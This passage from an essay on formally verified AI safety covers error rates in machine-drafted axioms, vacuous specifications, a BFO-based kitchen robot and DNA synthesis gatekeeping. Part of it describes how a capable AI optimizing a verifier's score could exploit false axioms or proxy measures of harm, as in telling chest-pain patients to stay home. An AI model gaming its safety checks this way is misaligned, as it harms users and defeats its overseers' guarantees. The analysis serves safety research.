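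Language models also reduce the labor of writing axioms. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote safety rules for household robots by having a language model draft each axiom from a safety document and cite the supporting sentences. A human expert then accepted, corrected or rejected each draft. This process produced 92 axioms in two days. At Lenat's rate, one person would have needed about three weeks. At 46 axioms a day, 10,000 would take less than a year and a million would take about 87 years, or one year for 87 such teams.

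The third column of the table is therefore the more serious problem, and 0.999 is a generous assumption, since the rough estimate for machine-written specifications after human review was 0.986. At that rate, the probability that 200 axioms are all faithful is 0.06. Being 99 percent sure that 10,000 axioms are all faithful would require an error rate of no more than about one in a million.

### Which errors matter

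These calculations overstate the danger in some respects. If a proof uses only 30 of the 10,000 axioms, the probability that all 30 are faithful is 0.97.

Some errors also make a model too strict instead of too lenient. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) has examples of both from language models that wrote specifications for programming problems. In one case, two models left out a fact about the input that was needed to prove a correct program correct. That error blocks useful work but does not let a bad program through. In another case, the program had to find pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1, but the specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so a program that paired 3 with 6 would have met it. If half of all errors only make the model too strict, the probability that 10,000 axioms contain no dangerous error rises to 0.007, which is still far too low for a guarantee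 about all of them.

The assumption of independence is harder to assess. Errors often have a common cause, as SNOMED CT's errors about arteries did. Common causes can make a flawless model more likely. If 10,000 axioms fall into 1,000 groups of ten that are right or wrong together, the probability that all are right is 0.37.

But common causes also weaken the checks that would justify a figure like 0.999. Suppose two reviewers each miss one error in seven. If their mistakes are independent, only one error in 49 gets past both. If they have the same misunderstandings, one in seven still does. Shared misunderstandings are a particular risk when language models review each other's work.

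The calculations also leave out the possibility that an AI system will find the errors by searching. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans the verifier would accept is harmful because of a false axiom. A system that chose among them at random would almost never pick a harmful one. But a capable system looks for the plan with the highest score, and a plan may score highest because of the false axiom. If the heating adviser's score depends on the money it saves, the highest-scoring plan is to turn off all the heating in January, unless the model contains the right axioms about cold.

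Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law. A measure may match what people want in ordinary situations but stop matching it when a system optimizes for the measure. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it constrains is good at planning.

Ammann suggests limiting the system's choices by having the verifier require a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The system could then either supply that solution or decline to answer. The DNA gatekeeper offers some of this protection, since the system can order only sequences that the board has approved. This protection is harder to arrange for advice, because most questions have many acceptable answers.

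### Guarantees that cover nothing

An axiom set that contradicts itself lets a prover derive any statement, as SUMO's contradictions did. Engineers can avoid this by writing the model as a simulator. A simulator computes the next state of the world from the current one, so running it always produces some behavior for the verifier to examine.

However, a guarantee usually comes with assumptions about when it applies, and these can conflict even if the simulator works perfectly. Suppose one engineer assumes that every DNA order is at least 200 letters long, because shorter sequences are hard to identify. Another assumes that no order is longer than 150 letters, because that is the longest message the software accepts. The verifier then proves:

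length(s) ≥ 200 ∧ length(s) ≤ 150 → safe(s)

No order meets both conditions, so the "if" half of the statement is always false. That makes the whole statement true of every sequence, including the smallpox genome, so the proof is valid but doesn't show that any sequence is safe.

Verification engineers call this vacuity. *VerusEval* (2026) explains that any program meets a specification if the conditions on the input are impossible to satisfy or the requirement on the output is always satisfied. In 2001, Beer and colleagues gave one of the first formal treatments of the problem and reported that about 20 percent of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first rounds of verification. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checks have since become standard in commercial model checkers, which test a design against a specification.

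In one such check, the engineer adds a requirement that is always false, such as 0 = 1, and runs the verifier again. If the verifier still reports success, no possible case reaches that requirement. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, part of the manual for a verification tool, describes this method and notes that vacuity in practice often comes from a combination of requirements. *KaPilot* (2026), a system in which language models write specifications, also looks for vacuous ones and sends them back for repair.

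The check detects only guarantees that cover no cases. If the engineers lower the minimum length from 200 letters to 150, the guarantee covers orders of exactly 150 letters and passes the check.

Cyc's microtheories would create similar conflicts in a safety proof. A proof that relied on one microtheory that assumes daylight and another that assumes darkness would not apply to any real place, because no place is light and dark at the same time.

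A guarantee can also be nearly worthless because the specification demands too little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs included no formal statement of what the result should be, so their proofs could not show that the results were right. Only 1.9 percent included a statement that referred to a separate specification, though Vempaty and colleagues point out that a statement can be meaningful without such a reference.

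Their own system requires the reference, yet 11 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15 percent on another. In their example of how this can happen, a program is supposed to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. The program can then return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

A rule about harmful advice could easily have the same fault. If the model's only harms are poisoning and electric shock, a verifier can prove that a chatbot's pension advice is harmless even when following it would lose the user money.

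### A kitchen robot built on BFO

Wu and colleagues' household robot is a useful test case because its safety model is an ontology of the older kind. They built the model on BFO, rejecting SUMO because its size makes it very hard to prove consistent, and Cyc because they wanted a framework rather than a ready-made store of knowledge.

A language model proposes a plan, and a separate program checks each step against the ontology. If the program finds a hazard, it reports the reasons, such as that the microwave is on and the pot is metal, and the language model revises the plan. In simulated household tasks, the full system took no hazardous actions, while a language model without these checks had a hazardous action rate of 11.9 percent. The full system still failed to reject about 12 percent of inherently unsafe tasks. With only one of its two sources of axioms, its rate of hazardous actions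 rose to 11 percent or 1 percent, depending on the source.

The result of zero also depends on correct information about the room. For the main test, the experimenters verified every scene description by hand. In a separate test, the system's method for describing a scene from images was 76.3 percent accurate. If each fact had that chance of being right and the errors were independent, a decision that relied on five facts would have all five right only 26 percent of the time.

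Wu and colleagues also fed the program contradictory or uncertain facts, such as an object made of both plastic and metal. It stopped and asked a question every time. But if the camera software misreports a steel bowl as ceramic, there is no contradiction to detect, and the bowl may go into the microwave.

Missing axioms are more dangerous in this design than in one that requires a proof of safety. The program looks for a proof that an action is hazardous, so it may approve the action if nobody has written the relevant axiom. Wu and colleagues give the example of putting a cat in a microwave, and propose a general axiom against running a microwave with a living thing inside. This is the kind of general knowledge that Lenat hoped would reduce brittleness, and it works if somebody thinks of the right generalization.

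For the same reason, the program must find every hazard that follows from its axioms, and Wu and colleagues chose a logic that makes this possible. Cyc's reasoning was incomplete, which was acceptable for answering questions because a missed conclusion usually leaves the user without an answer. In the kitchen, a missed conclusion could let the robot go ahead with a hazardous action.

### Where Cyc is a poor guide

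Lenat wanted Cyc to eventually learn by itself about any subject, and its critics judged it by that standard. A safety model only has to support bounds on what can go wrong, so it can leave most questions unanswered. Cyc's failure to become generally intelligent is therefore weak evidence against a DNA gatekeeper.

A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* similarly objected that Dickson had attacked a much stronger claim about DNA synthesis than Dalrymple and colleagues had made.

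Engineers can also change the world to fit a safety model, by locking the room that contains the synthesis machine or disconnecting the machine from the network. Lenat's team could not do this, because a model of common sense has to cover the world as it is.

In other respects, Cyc had the easier task, because its mistakes were less dangerous. An analyst could ignore its output about dolphins at Hoover Dam. But if a verifier approves a dangerous DNA sequence because of an equally bad axiom, the DNA synthesizer will print that sequence.

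Much of Cyc's common sense is also in the wrong form for a guarantee. Most of its rules are true by default, such as the rule that people follow the instructions on a medicine bottle. That is good enough for a sensible guess, but a safety proof would have to replace "by default" with "always", which is false, or with a bound such as "at least 80 percent of the time". Cyc's builders once invented such numbers, but the builders of a safety model would have to measure them.

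The working methods of the more successful projects carry over better than Cyc's axioms. The Gene Ontology and SNOMED CT have narrow subjects, fairly simple logic and outside users who report mistakes. A DNA gatekeeper could have all of these, but its users would report only some of the mistakes. Researchers would complain if it refused a harmless order. A customer who received a dangerous sequence approved by mistake might not notice, and one who wanted it would have no reason to complain.

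### What the terms are attached to

If people choose the terms of a safety model, they don't have to find those terms inside a neural network. For cases where they do, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once proposed using Cyc. In *Let's buy out Cyc for use in AGI interpretability systems*, he suggested paying Cycorp to release its knowledge base so that researchers could match parts of a trained AI system to Cyc's concepts. He valued Cyc's unambiguous labels, which would distinguish a friend in the Quaker sense from an ordinary friend. Researchers would test a match by checking whether the AI system was consistent with Cyc's statements about the concept.

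Byrnes marked the post as badly outdated in January 2026, but the test could still help when part of a safety specification is a learned classifier, because disagreement would be a useful warning. Agreement would show only that the two sets of statements fit together, as the axioms about a coin in a purse also fit a set of numbers, and not that either set is true of the world.

Instruments can supply much of that connection for the DNA gatekeeper, but for advice most of it has to come from people, who must decide which outcomes count as harm. Suppose a student asks whether to skip a family dinner to study for an exam. Staying home might help the student pass but hurt their mother's feelings. A verifier needs a yes-or-no answer about whether that is harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has edge cases on which people disagree. Two BFO experts chose the same category for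 an everyday travel term only a little over half the time, even though few people have strong feelings about questions such as whether clubbing is a process.

Goodhart's law applies to the choice of terms as well as to the axioms about them. Developers could replace "harm" with something easier to measure, such as whether the user goes to the hospital within 30 days. The verifier could then apply a precise rule, but the AI system could satisfy it by telling people with chest pain to stay home.

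Even a perfect definition of harm would not give the verifier all the information it needs. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson points out that a chatbot's developers cannot know in advance how someone will use its answer. The user may post it online or put it in a political speech, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Worden adds that an AI system would often have little specific evidence about what a user is thinking.

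Developers can make the advice problem more like the DNA problem if they give up most of what a chatbot can do. For example, a pharmacy might limit its chatbot to 500 answers that its pharmacists have approved, including "please speak to a pharmacist". A verifier could prove that the chatbot gives only those answers, but not that an answer is safe for the customer who receives it, because the pharmacists approved it without knowing what other medicines that customer takes.
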